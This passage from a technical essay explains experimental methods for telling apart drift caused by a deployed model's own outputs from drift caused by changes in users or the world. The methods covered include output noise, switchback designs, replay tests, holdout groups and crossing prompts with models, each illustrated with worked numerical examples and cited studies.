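In Wisconsin, some similar pupils received different labels only because the state had to draw its lines somewhere. An operator can create such differences deliberately, by changing some outputs for reasons unrelated to the inputs or to anything else going on in the world. Suppose the tutoring system calculates $w x_t$ as before but adds a random number $\nu_t$ before it sets the exercises. Tomorrow's questions then follow

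$$x_{t+1} = (a + \beta w)\,x_t + \beta\,\nu_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

The old log determined only the sum $a + \beta w$. The new log also determines $\beta$, the slope of tomorrow's questions against $\nu_t$. After the drift, $\beta$ is 0.4 if the world changed and 0.8 if the users did. Subtracting $\beta w$ from the persistence of 0.9 then gives $a$.

The slope measures a causal effect because the random numbers do not depend on exams, timetables or earlier questions, and can affect tomorrow's questions only through the exercises. Passive methods also require some form of independence. Cheng and colleagues, for example, assume that the shocks that move users are independent over time, which can be false during an exam season. An experimenter who draws the random numbers knows that they are independent.

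The experiment measures how users react only while the noise is running. An operator who starts it after the alarm and finds $\beta = 0.8$ still does not know whether $\beta$ has changed. The earlier persistence of 0.7 fits both $\beta = 0.4$ with $a = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.8$ with $a = 0.3$. In the second case, users always reacted this strongly and the world changed. To attribute the drift, the operator needs estimates from before and after it, which is a good reason to run a little noise all the time.

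### How far the variation has to reach

Without further assumptions, noise reveals the effects only of outputs that it sometimes produces. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call the corresponding condition output overlap. A new model satisfies it if, for all features $x$ and every range $S$ of predictions,

$$P[f_{\text{new}}(x) \in S] > 0 \;\Longrightarrow\; P[f_{\text{old}}(x) \in S] > 0$$

Records collected under the old model identify the average outcome under the new one, provided that, for each kind of person, the old model sometimes made every prediction the new model might make.

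Suppose a bank raises or lowers each applicant's predicted risk of default by up to two percentage points. Applicants whom the model rates at 10 percent receive predictions between 8 and 12 percent. The bank can then learn from its records what would happen if a new model rated these applicants at 11 percent, but not if it rated them at 20 percent.

Noise from a Laplace distribution has no upper or lower limit, so in theory it identifies the effect of every possible prediction, but large deviations are too rare to be useful in practice. If the noise has a scale of one percentage point, about one applicant in 44,000 receives a prediction at least ten points too high.

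A system may already contain suitable noise. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues mention differential privacy, which adds noise to published figures to protect the people in the data. They also point out that if a prediction affects people only through a later decision, such as whether to grant a loan, randomness in the decision is enough and the prediction can stay exact.

### Adding noise to a live predictor

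Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager (2015), in *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale*, describe a feedback loop involving a classifier that estimates whether a search query has commercial intent, partly from the average price that advertisers pay per click. Another engineering team starts to fetch more candidate ads for queries that the classifier rates as commercial. More ads compete for those queries, the price per click rises, and the classifier becomes more confident that they are commercial. The classifier's owners could easily miss this loop, because nobody has retrained the classifier and they may not know that the other team is using it.

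If they knew, they could switch off the other team's rule for some queries and compare the results. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, proposed a method that works even if the owners do not know how the feedback arises. They define feedback as the difference between the next prediction and what it would have been if the model had never published any predictions. To detect it, the owners publish $\hat y_t + \nu_t$ instead of $\hat y_t$, keep a record of the noise, and regress the next prediction on it. If the feedback is linear, the slope of this regression estimates its strength, with standard error

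$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat y_{t+1})}{n\,\sigma_\nu^2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of separate items and $\sigma_\nu$ is the standard deviation of the noise.

In the tutoring example, suppose the loop equations hold separately for each of 10,000 students, and the system adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each student's exercises. Wager and colleagues' slope is for the next output rather than the next input, so it equals $w\beta$, which is 0.2 if the world changed and 0.4 if the users did. The variance of the outputs after the drift is 1.32, so the standard error is $\sqrt{1.32/(10{,}000 \times 0.01)}$, or about 0.11, which is too large to distinguish the two explanations reliably. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 53,000 students.

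A better calculation needs far fewer students. Today's output helps to predict tomorrow's, so the analyst can first subtract from each student's next output the average for students with the same current output. Wager and colleagues prove that the variance in the formula then falls to the part that today's output does not explain. In the tutoring loop this part is 0.25, so 10,000 students are enough for a standard error of 0.05. Doubling the noise would halve the standard error.

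This comparison is between students on the same day. An exam that makes everyone's questions harder raises the average difficulty, but it has no extra effect on students whose exercises happened to be harder. The operator can therefore repeat the estimate each month to see whether students' reaction to harder exercises is changing.

Feedback often has thresholds, as when the advertising team acts only on queries above a certain score. Wager and colleagues allow for this by replacing the slope with a curve $f$:

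$$\hat y_{t+1} - \mu(\hat y_t) = f(\hat y_t + \nu_t) - \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[f(\hat y_t + \nu)\big] + \eta_t$$

Here $\mu(\hat y_t)$ is the average next prediction given the current one, and $\eta_t$ is the remaining natural variation. The analyst first estimates $\mu$, then fits a curve to what is left, with a jump wherever a threshold seems likely. If the noise is small, only queries near the threshold show the jump, because only they can cross it.

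The equation contains only differences between values of $f$, so adding the same constant to the whole curve changes nothing. The data therefore do not determine the curve's intercept, so Wager and colleagues set the average feedback to zero, a choice they call rather arbitrary. Suppose that having a tutor makes every student ask questions that are one unit harder, whatever exercises the tutor sets. The noise varies the exercises, but every student still has a tutor, so the method misses this effect. If the tutor launched in September, the operator could easily attribute the shift to the start of the school year instead.

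Wager and colleagues' pilot study used data from a classifier in a live search engine, but they simulated the feedback. They fitted the model on half of roughly 100,000 historical records and used the other half to simulate five periods of feedback. The simulation used about half a dozen rules that raised certain features by a random amount when those features were already high and the published prediction was positive. At each step they added noise to the predictions with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the log-odds scale, so a one-standard-deviation increase would move a prediction of 50 percent to about 52.5 percent.

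Because the researchers created the feedback, they could compare their estimate with the truth. The estimated curve had roughly the right shape, even though their feedback rules broke the method's assumption that feedback depends only on the published prediction and adds to whatever would have happened anyway. In further simulations with 100,000 pairs of predictions and stronger noise, the method recovered six different patterns, including one with no feedback. These results are encouraging for the statistical method, but they do not show how much feedback the real search engine had, because no live user or system responded to a noisy prediction in the pilot.

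Chamandy and colleagues also simulated using the estimate to remove feedback. Their model made weekly predictions for 100,000 items over a year, and each published prediction added 0.3 times its value to the next week's input. With noise of 0.1, the first corrected predictions were about as bad as uncorrected ones, but the error soon fell, though unevenly. Noise of 0.7 seemed about right. With noise of 1.3, the predictions started out poor, and the extra stability later did not make up for it.

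The same correction can help attribute drift. After the analyst subtracts the effect of past predictions, any remaining drift comes from the world or from a uniform shift of the kind the method misses. Feedback from a prediction lasted only a week in the simulation, but in the tutoring loop it carries over from day to day, so the analyst would have to subtract the effects of all earlier exercises.

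### Switching between models

An operator can also change the whole rule. In the tutoring system after the drift, halving $w$ to 0.25 brings the persistence to 0.8 if the world changed and to 0.7 if the users changed, so the operator can tell which explanation is right by measuring the persistence after the switch.

The operator does not need to have these two explanations in mind beforehand. Let $\hat a$ and $\hat\beta$ be any pair of values that fits the log under both rules, $w_1$ and $w_2$. Then

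$$\hat a + \hat\beta w_1 = a + \beta w_1, \qquad \hat a + \hat\beta w_2 = a + \beta w_2$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $(\hat\beta - \beta)(w_1 - w_2) = 0$, so $\hat\beta$ must equal $\beta$ whenever the rules differ. *Identification of Closed Loop Systems* derives the same result for a controller that splits its time between two settings. The split affects the precision of the estimates but not whether they are unique.

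The estimate of $\beta$ can still be too imprecise. With 1,000 daily observations under each rule, its standard error is about 0.1, which is small enough to distinguish 0.4 from 0.8, but with 100 it is about 0.3, which is too large. A bigger change of rule makes the estimate more precise. Setting $w$ to zero, so that exercises have the same difficulty every day, would reduce the standard error with 1,000 observations to about 0.06, but students would no longer get exercises suited to them.

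The calculation also requires $a$ and $\beta$ to stay the same. Suppose the world explanation is true, with $a = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.4$, but $a$ falls to 0.6 just as the operator lowers $w$ to 0.25. The persistence is then 0.7, and the operator wrongly concludes that the users changed. An ordinary model update is hard to learn from for the same reason, but here the operator chooses the dates and can switch more than once. If $a$ rises by the same amount each period, using the rules in the order old, new, new, old makes its average equal under both. Choosing the order at random also protects, on average, against unanticipated changes.

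Economists and technology companies call these designs switchback experiments. They suit studies of model updates because a switch changes everyone's outputs at once, so the result includes any influence users have on one another.

However, a switchback yields little independent evidence, even when the log is large. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) notes that switchbacks can produce many observations but relatively few independent assignments. A chatbot company that randomly chooses which model to run each day for 20 days may record a hundred million messages, but it has made only 20 random assignments. A news story on one of those days can affect millions of messages together.

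Effects that outlast a switch can also reverse the apparent direction of a model's effect. Suppose a new model raises usage by one unit on the day it runs, and by two more units in total over the following days, when the old model is back. In a simple comparison, those two units would count toward the old model, and the new one would appear to lower usage by one. *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (2026) found this reversal in simulations once the carryover was strong enough. It also found that when one experimental unit's treatment affects others, techniques that narrow the confidence interval make an analyst more likely to confidently report an effect in the wrong direction.

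One remedy is to leave each model in place for longer and discard the first part of each period. Longer periods let the effects of earlier models fade but allow fewer switches. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes this trade-off and presents a design that randomises the length of each period and optimises the distribution of lengths. The test in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* controls its false-alarm rate without assumptions about the distribution of outcomes, but the analyst has to know how long carryover lasts, which is hard to know for a chatbot whose users form habits.

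Instead of alternating between two models, an operator could keep deploying slightly altered versions of one and observe how the data respond. Lee and Zrnic study this approach in their mixture of outside and model-caused change. They prove that some algorithm of this type keeps its total excess loss over $T$ rounds, compared with the best model for each round, below a constant times

$$d\sqrt{T}\,\Big(1 + \sum_t \Delta_t\Big)$$

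if the loss is convex in the model's parameters once users' reactions are included. Here $d$ is the number of parameters and $\Delta_t$ is the distance that the best model moves in one round. The bound shows that the average excess loss shrinks to zero only if the total movement grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$, so the world has to settle down. The factor $d$ also makes it uninformative for a model with billions of parameters. And the guarantee concerns the loss, so an operator could perform well by this standard without learning how much of the drift users had caused.

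### A drift detector that makes its own predictions

Gower-Winter and colleagues combined switching with drift detection in CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, a method that tests whether predictions affect which cases arrive later. It divides the range of one feature into groups, then predicts class 1 for every case in one group and class 0 for every case in the next, regardless of what a trained model would predict. After a fixed number of cases, called the trial length, it swaps the predictions.

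A lender could approve every applicant above a certain income and reject everyone below it for 1,000 applications, then do the opposite for the next 1,000. If approvals attract similar applicants, high earners should become more common during the first trial and less common during the second, whereas a general rise in incomes would continue through both. The detector therefore compares the first and last 100 cases of each trial, and a statistical test checks whether the mix of cases changed differently after correct and incorrect predictions.

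The main experiments used artificial data with one feature and two classes. Each prediction that matched a case's class made similar cases slightly more likely to appear. Gower-Winter and colleagues generated 100,000 cases per run, with a default trial length of 1,000, and repeated each setting 50 times. Detection improved with stronger feedback and with longer trials, which give the feedback more time to build up.

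With no feedback, the detector still raised an alarm in 0 to 20 percent of runs, depending on the experiment. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this rate low, but at their 1 percent significance level, one would expect about one false alarm in 50 runs even with a separate test for each class, and the highest observed rate is equivalent to ten in 50. A single alarm is therefore weaker evidence of feedback than one would infer from its p-value.

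They compared CheckerBoard with ADWIN, which looks for changes in the features, and with DDM, another standard detector, which looks for a rise in the model's error rate. They ran both detectors with two classifiers, one that guessed at random and one that predicted class 1 whenever the feature was above zero. Random guesses did not set off a feedback loop, so there was no drift to find. With the other classifier, ADWIN did better than CheckerBoard, although its alarms do not show the cause of the drift. DDM failed in every setting. The loop brought in more cases that the classifier already got right, so the error rate fell, and an operator who watches only for rising errors could miss this kind of self-fulfilling loop.

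When there was no feedback, CheckerBoard rarely flagged outside changes, whether sudden or gradual. Its detection rate fell sharply when sudden changes came more often than the predictions swapped. Longer trials reveal weaker feedback but leave more time for outside changes.

A slow outside change can also cause a false detection or hide real feedback. If a cluster of cases drifts from one group into the next before a trial ends, the detector may count the resulting change in the mix as an effect of the predictions. The regular schedule makes this worse, because outside changes that moved back and forth in step with the swaps would cause errors however long the detector ran. Randomly choosing which group gets which prediction before each trial would keep these errors from building up, though a single trial could still give a wrong result.

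Gower-Winter and colleagues then added simulated feedback to three real datasets. Detection was nearly perfect for water quality and loan applications, except at the weakest setting. For credit-card fraud, where one would expect people to react to a model, the method failed at every strength. Only 0.172 percent of those transactions were fraudulent, so before any feedback builds up, about 84 percent of windows of 100 transactions contain no fraud, which leaves the detector very few cases to count.

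The method also detects feedback less reliably once a model has brought its own data close to a stable point. When CheckerBoard classified every case, it detected a given level of feedback in all runs. The detection rate fell to 58 percent when the ordinary classifier handled a random quarter of cases, and to 4 percent when it handled half. The ordinary classifier had quickly filled each side of the range with the class it predicted there, which left little room for further change. Using narrower groups ensured that some cases on each side always received the wrong prediction. This restored full detection when the ordinary classifier handled a quarter of cases, but raised the rate to only 12 percent when it handled half.

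### Random predictions before a model exists

A follow-up paper, *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026), tests for an effect on outcomes instead of on later inputs. The test can take place before anyone trains a model. While collecting data, the experimenter randomly gives each case a prediction of 0 or 1, then compares the outcomes of the two groups. Comparing groups formed by a real classifier would be misleading, because a classifier is supposed to put different kinds of people in different groups.

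If the outcome occurs with probability $\alpha_0$ after one prediction and $\alpha_1$ after the other, they estimate that each group needs at least

$$N = 3.84 \cdot \frac{2\,\bar\alpha\,(1 - \bar\alpha)}{(\alpha_1 - \alpha_0)^2}$$

cases for a test at the 5 percent level, where $\bar\alpha$ is the average of the two probabilities. Suppose 8 percent of borrowers default after a low-risk rating and 11 percent after a high-risk one. The formula gives about 730 borrowers per group. However, it finds the size at which the typical result is only just significant, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the bank would need about 1,500 per group. Halving the difference between the two default rates roughly quadruples the requirement.

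Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects that are too small to detect with a given number of cases. An operator whose experiment finds no effect can conclude only that any reaction from users is probably smaller than a certain size.

Gower-Winter and Krempl also looked for real data with randomly assigned predictions and found a close substitute in records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion retailer. For some visitors, the site had randomized the position of each recommended item on the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a significant effect on clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). This does not establish that men and women differ, since significance can differ even when the true effects are similar.

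The effect in the men's data was tiny, and only about 0.05 percent of recommendations led to a click. When Gower-Winter and Krempl drew repeated samples from these data, the test detected the effect in 52 percent of samples of 100,000 and 9 percent of samples of 10,000.

The test assumes that a prediction affects everyone in roughly the same way. If a high-risk rating makes half of borrowers more careful and pushes the other half into default, the averages may be equal and the test will detect no effect. The test is also harder to run when outcomes take years to appear, because the experimenter must either wait or use only the cases that have already finished.

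### The price of varying outputs

Every method in this section gives some people an output that the operator would not otherwise have chosen, which is often least acceptable for the people most exposed to the model's influence. If all 3,000 borrowers in the example above would normally have received a low-risk rating, giving half of them a high-risk one would cause about 45 extra defaults. In hospitals, a random prediction could mean that a patient in danger gets no warning. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues list users' welfare and the commercial value of accurate predictions among the reasons operators may refuse to randomise.

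Gower-Winter and Krempl conclude that it may be inappropriate to deploy a model at all when the effect of its predictions is subtle and experiments are costly or unethical, unless a method without interventions can detect the effect. That seems too strict as a general rule, since a subtle effect may be harmless. It is more convincing when a small change in probability affects many people or does serious harm.

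Small changes can make experiments much less disruptive. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes how a company that helps customers find professionals randomised part of its live search ranking over an extended period. The most disruptive change, swapping the first two results, occurred in only about one in eleven of the randomised searches, and the company considered the overall disruption tolerable. Position on the page affected contacts much less than the company had estimated from ordinary records, so it had been overvaluing professionals low on the page and undervaluing those near the top.

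The best kind of noise depends on how it does harm. Wager and colleagues suggest that if only the largest deviation matters, the operator should add or subtract the same fixed amount at random, which gives the most variation for a given maximum deviation. For a chatbot, the operator also has to decide what to vary, because an answer is not a single number. Randomly lengthening some answers shows how users react to length, but not how they react to a more confident tone or to better code.

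Outsiders can run some of these experiments without the operator's help or access to its logs. *An engine not a camera* (2024) used a browser extension called Powermeter to rearrange the results that people saw on Google and Bing, and measured how their clicks changed. This gives evidence about a search engine's influence on its users, but not about how websites would adapt if the search engine changed its ranking for everyone.

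Slow reactions are the hardest to measure. In the tutoring loop after a user change, making one day's exercises one unit harder raises the next day's questions by 0.8 units. Making every day's exercises one unit harder eventually raises the questions by $0.8/(1 - 0.9) = 8$ units, because each day's effect carries over into the next. An analyst can calculate the long-run effect from the one-day effect only if the equation holds and includes everything that changes. Students who gradually come to rely on hints, or lose interest in a subject, may not react measurably to a single day of altered exercises.

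A longer experiment would catch more of these reactions, but it might leave effects that the operator cannot undo. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* argues that even the owner of the most popular search engine could not run a clean experiment on its ranking rule, because each setting would permanently change which pages people visit and link to, and the next setting would start from a different web.

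## Experiments that hold the model or the users fixed

Randomly varying single outputs mostly reveals quick reactions. To study slower ones, an operator can hold one part of the loop fixed, for months if necessary, and let the rest change. Feeding old inputs to a new model shows whether the model has changed. Leaving some users on the old model shows what would have happened without the new one. Running both groups' prompts through both models helps separate the effect of new prompts from that of a new model.

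### Replaying the same questions

A replay test runs a fixed set of inputs through successive versions of a model. Because the inputs are identical, changes in the world or the users cannot explain a difference in the outputs beyond what chance would produce.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of the same 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. The standard error of each difference is about 2 points, so both models had clearly changed.

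The apparent size of the change depends on the test questions. Half of the numbers were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 called almost every number composite. It correctly classified 99.8 percent of the composite numbers and 2.4 percent of the primes. On a test set of only composite numbers, this version would have looked nearly perfect.

A fixed set therefore becomes less useful as users' prompts change. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which classifies failures of AI systems in use, lists longer prompts as a cause of declining quality, and a set of short prompts from two years ago would not detect that decline. Test questions can also end up in a model's training data, which improves its answers to those questions more than to others. Some correct answers go out of date. The operator can deal with much of this by sampling recent prompts every month and running them through both the old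 and new versions of the model, while keeping the old set for continuity. But a company that rents a chatbot can no longer compare the two versions once the provider retires the old one.

*Evaluation Blindness* classes both silent provider updates and shifts in users' inputs as "model drift". Replaying fixed inputs distinguishes them, because a shift in what users send cannot alter the answers to those inputs. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, gives the example of a travel assistant that is instructed to recommend non-stop flights first but occasionally fails to do so after an unannounced update. No error message appears, so the guide recommends running test prompts continuously, not only before a release.

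Frequent replays also help to date a change. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to fixed benchmark questions monthly and daily, without trying to explain why they changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 commercial model services every hour for more than four months, requesting only the probabilities for a single token (a word or part of one). It found 37 suspected changes at 29 services. All but three affected models whose weights anyone can download, so choosing an open model does not guarantee that a provider will keep serving the same one. The changes remain unconfirmed because two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they could not share details.

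A very sensitive test can detect changes that do not matter to users. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tests whether a model's parameters are exactly the same as before. Its list of possible changes includes further training, new standing instructions and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Quantization might shift many probabilities slightly but leave nearly every answer the same. To explain a drop in users' success rate, an operator also has to check that the change was large enough to cause it on the kinds of prompts users send.

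A replay cannot measure how users react to the new answers, because no user sees them. GPT-4's average answer about primes shrank from 638 characters to 4, and real users might have responded by rephrasing their questions or leaving. Conversations are also hard to replay. A user's third message responds to the old model's second answer, so sending it to a new model that answered differently can produce an exchange that no real user would have had.

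### Leaving some users on the old version

A holdout is a group of users whom the operator keeps off a system, or on an old version of it, for comparison. Suppose a tutoring company updates its system in January but leaves a random tenth of students on the old version. By June, questions have become 5 points harder among students with the update and 2 points harder in the holdout. Both groups had the same exams and news, so 2 points of the increase would have happened without the update, and the update caused the other 3.

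The 2 points may include the holdout students' continuing reactions to the old version as well as change in the world. To remove those reactions, the company would need students with no tutoring system. But those students send no questions, so the company would have to compare something other than inputs, such as exam results. People without access also tend to find a rival chatbot, and the comparison is then between two chatbots.

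Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that companies such as Facebook run thousands of experiments and keep a holdout group away from all the changes to measure their cumulative effect. Facebook's holdout let him study the effects of advertising over nine years.

When a holdout is used to compare outcomes, the difference between the two groups combines two effects. If the tutoring company compares success rates instead of questions, the difference includes both better answers from the new model and changes in how students use it.

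### How Google measured what users learn

People who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore them, and people who see good ones become more willing to click. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how Google measured this kind of user change in its search engine. Suppose Google shows extra ads to a random group of users for three months. These invented click rates separate the immediate effect from the learned one:

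| | Users who have had the usual ads | Users who have had extra ads |
|---|---|---|
| Shown the usual ads today | 10% | 9% |
| Shown extra ads today | 8% | 7% |

An ordinary experiment compares a 10 percent click rate with a 7 percent rate among users shown extra ads. Two of the three points are an immediate effect, because the extra ads are less relevant and attract fewer clicks even from people who have never seen them before. The remaining point comes from what users have learned. The immediate effect is hard to subtract because it can vary with the season and with other updates, and learned effects are often much smaller. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to correct for this variation with a statistical model.

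Google solved the problem by adding a post-period, in which both groups see the usual ads after the three months are over. This gives the comparison of 10 with 9 percent. The system and the date are now the same for both groups, so only their past experience can explain the difference. However, Google has to wait until the treatment ends to measure it. Users may also begin to unlearn their habits once the usual ads return, so it is better to measure early in the post-period.

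The cookie-cookie-day design gives results sooner. Google identified users by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser. Each day it showed the extra ads to a new random group from a large pool of cookies that otherwise received the usual ads. Comparing these daily groups with users who got the extra ads every day gives 8 and 7 percent.

Google used this design on ten changes to the number or ranking of ads. Its long-term studies usually lasted about three months. Users' willingness to click rose or fell depending on the quality of the ads they had seen, and gradually approached a new level. Exponential curves with a single learning rate fit all ten cases reasonably well. Click rates kept drifting long after each change, so an operator who looked only for an update in the week of the drift would have missed the cause. Google used the results to change how it ranks ads and to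 cut the number of ads on phones by about half over two years.

Gwern's *Banner Ads Considered Harmful* quotes more details from the team's conference paper. Google introduced one of the reductions over ten weeks, to another tenth of its traffic each week, and compared each group with a holdout. The rate of clicks per ad rose at once and then kept climbing, by up to about 20 percent in the paper's chart. The researchers found no statistically significant learned effect on the number of users or on how many tasks each brought to the search engine. They suspected Google's focus on ad quality was the reason, since experiments on other sites had found effects on overall use.

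A staggered launch also solves the problem with cohort analysis from the section on chatbot records, which could not separate experience, joining date and calendar date. If Google assigns people to the weekly groups at random, the groups contain the same kinds of people, so there is no trend in who joins. Any difference between two groups on the same day then comes from how long each has had the new ads.

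LinkedIn applied Google's approach to logged-in members. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) compared about a million members who had closely spaced ads throughout with about 50 million who saw them only 0.42 percent of the time. After three months, the learned effects on clicks and revenue were much smaller than the immediate ones. But most of the learned effects were still growing, especially among less active members, so three months was too short to show their final size.

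These designs require many users and changes to a company's experimentation software. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a less demanding method that Microsoft uses, which tracks how the gap between two fixed groups changes. On the msn.com homepage, Microsoft replaced a link to Outlook.com with one that opened its Mail app. Clicks on the Mail button rose by 28 percent, and clicks on the button next to it rose by 27 percent. The increase on the Mail button then shrank rapidly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe that users had clicked out of confusion and then learned what the new button did.

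In the invented example, the gap would grow from 2 points at the start to 3 after three months, and Microsoft's method would attribute the extra point to learning. That would be wrong if the extra ads had become less relevant after Christmas. Sadeghi and colleagues think such interactions are rarely large enough to cause serious bias, but Hohnhold and colleagues found that they could outweigh the effect of what users had learned. The risk is greater when the learned effect is small. Adding a third group that switches to the new version later removes the problem, because the company can then compare two groups using the same version on the same date.

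All these designs require the company to recognise the same person for months. In an experiment that removed news from search results, Google counted someone who searched both logged in and logged out as two users, so the same person can end up in both groups (*EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content*, 2025). If people in each group spend a fifth of their time on the other group's version, and the effects are proportional to time, a true gap of 10 points appears as 6.

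### Crossing prompts with models

Suppose a chatbot's average score rises from 60 to 72 after an update, and users have also changed how they write prompts. If the operator still has both models and both sets of prompts, it can test every combination:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompts | 60 | 66 |
| New prompts | 61 | 72 |

The new model adds 6 points with the old prompts and 11 with the new ones. The new prompts add 1 point with the old model and 6 with the new one. Therefore, 5 points appear only when both are present. More data would make the four scores more precise, but it would not show how to divide those 5 points between the model and the prompts. One reasonable convention is the Shapley value, which averages over both orders of making the changes and gives the model 8.5 points and the prompts 3.5.

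The useful figure depends on the decision. The new model added 6 points on the day of the update, when users were still writing their old prompts. If the operator rolls it back now, the score will at first fall by 11 points, from 72 to 61, and it may fall by one more if users return to their old prompts.

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* provides a real table of this kind from an experiment with DALL-E. Jahani, Manning and colleagues randomly assigned participants to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with automatic prompt rewriting, without telling them which one. Each person had 25 minutes and at least ten attempts to reproduce a target image, and the best fifth earned a bonus. The analysis covered 1,893 people. The researchers generated ten images per prompt and used a neural network to measure their similarity to the target. Several weeks later, they ran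 the prompts from the first two groups through both models, all at the same time, so that an unannounced update could not affect only some of the combinations.

The table shows the average gain in similarity compared with DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2:

| | On DALL-E 2 | On DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts by DALL-E 2 users | 0 | 0.0084 |
| Prompts by DALL-E 3 users | 0.0020 | 0.0164 |

The total gain of 0.0164 is about a fifth of a standard deviation. Jahani and colleagues attribute 51 percent of it to the model and nearly all the rest to the prompts. They changed the model first, as happens in a real upgrade. Changing the prompts first would attribute 88 percent to the model and 12 percent to the prompts, and averaging the two orders gives about 70 and 30 percent. The finding that users' adaptation produced half the gain therefore holds only when the model is changed first.

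The adapted prompts produced a gain of 0.0020 on the old model, DALL-E 2, which was not statistically significant. They also did no measurable harm, which is mildly reassuring for an operator considering a rollback.

An interaction is to be expected if good prompts matter more when the model can follow them. Jahani and colleagues express quality as

$$Q = 1 - e^{-m s z}$$

where $m$ is the model's capacity, $s$ the user's skill and $z$ the effort put into prompts. Capacity and effort multiply each other, so neither has a share of its own. If each unit of effort costs the user $k$, the best amount of effort is $z^* = \ln(ms/k)/(ms)$. The paper states that effort rises with capacity, but the formula implies this only while $ms$ is less than about 2.7 times $k$. Beyond that point effort falls, because a very capable model needs less instruction. A better model could therefore make prompts either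 longer or shorter. In the experiment, DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts that were 24 percent longer.

The interaction can be much larger than this. Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on prime numbers without the instruction to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 59.6 percent in March to 51.0 in June without the instruction, and from 84.0 to 51.1 with it. If users had learned to add the instruction between those months, accuracy would have fallen by 8.5 points, from 59.6 to 51.1. Counting the model's change first attributes a loss of 8.6 points to the model and a gain of 0.1 to the users, while counting the users' change first attributes a loss of 32.9 points to the model and a gain of 24.4 to the users.

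In the group with automatic rewriting, GPT-4 silently revised participants' prompts before DALL-E 3 received them, which removed 58 percent of the gain over DALL-E 2. An operator who logged only the revised prompts could mistake the introduction of such a rewriter for a change in how users write, so the log has to include what people typed.

Random assignment ensured that the model had caused the systematic differences between the groups' prompts. In a live system, prompts from June may differ from January's for reasons unrelated to the update. A holdout group kept on the old model makes it possible to separate the effect of those other changes, which testing all four combinations cannot do. Suppose the old prompts in the first table come from holdout users in June, and the new prompts come from users who have the update that month. If January's prompts score 57 on the old model, the total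 gain since January is 15 points. Three of those points would have been gained without the update, and the update caused the other 12. The table then shows how those 12 points depend on the model and on users' adaptation to it.

### When the holdout is not separate

These calculations assume that the update does not affect the holdout. Suppose an update to a tutoring system raises students' scores by 6 points directly. Students also pass on what they learn to their friends, which adds 3 points in both groups, and a better school syllabus adds another 2 in both. Scores rise by 11 points among students with the update and by 5 in the holdout. The company would attribute 6 of the 11 points to the update and 5 to the world, but the update caused 9 and the syllabus caused 2.

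Randomising whole groups or periods can reduce this problem. To test whether banner ads reduced traffic to his website, Gwern randomised two-day periods instead of individual visitors, because annoyed readers might share fewer links and so reduce visits from people who had never seen the ads. People outside the experiment can also react to the system as a whole. Hohnhold and colleagues note that experiments on users cannot capture how advertisers respond to a change. If teachers set different homework because most students now use a chatbot, students in the holdout group get the new homework too.

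Models can also influence each other through their training data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. It arises when a company compares two algorithms but trains both on data from all users. In their simplified model, the outcome for user $i$ is

$$Y_i = b(z_i) + M\,d(z_i) + \sum_j g(z_i, z_j)\,w_{ij}$$

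Here $z_i$ is the algorithm that user $i$ gets and $b$ is its direct effect. $M$ is the number of items it can recommend, and $d$ is the benefit of each. The weight $w_{ij}$ measures how much user $j$'s data influence user $i$'s recommendations, and $g$ is the value of those data, which depends on both users' algorithms.

For example, suppose a new algorithm recommends more recently published videos. Many are poor, so each user watches one video fewer per month. But the data reveal which new videos are good, and an algorithm trained entirely on such data gains three views per user. If the gain is proportional to the amount of such data, monthly views are:

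| | Users of the new algorithm | Users of the old algorithm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the same algorithm | 102 | 100 | +2 |
| Half use each, with shared data | 100.5 | 101.5 | −1 |
| A tenth stay on the old one, with shared data | 101.7 | 102.7 | −1 |
| Half use each, with separate data | 100.5 | 100 | +0.5 |

With shared data, the new algorithm seems to do harm, although it would help if everyone had it. The small holdout is just as misleading about drift. Its users go from 100 to 102.7 views after the launch. The company would conclude that the world had changed, but the entire increase came from the new algorithm's data.

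Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users, 1,000 items and four algorithms. Sharing data between algorithms biased the results in most cases, and in the worst cases it inflated how often users accepted an algorithm's recommendations nearly tenfold. The bias was often asymmetric because one algorithm benefited more from its competitor's data than vice versa.

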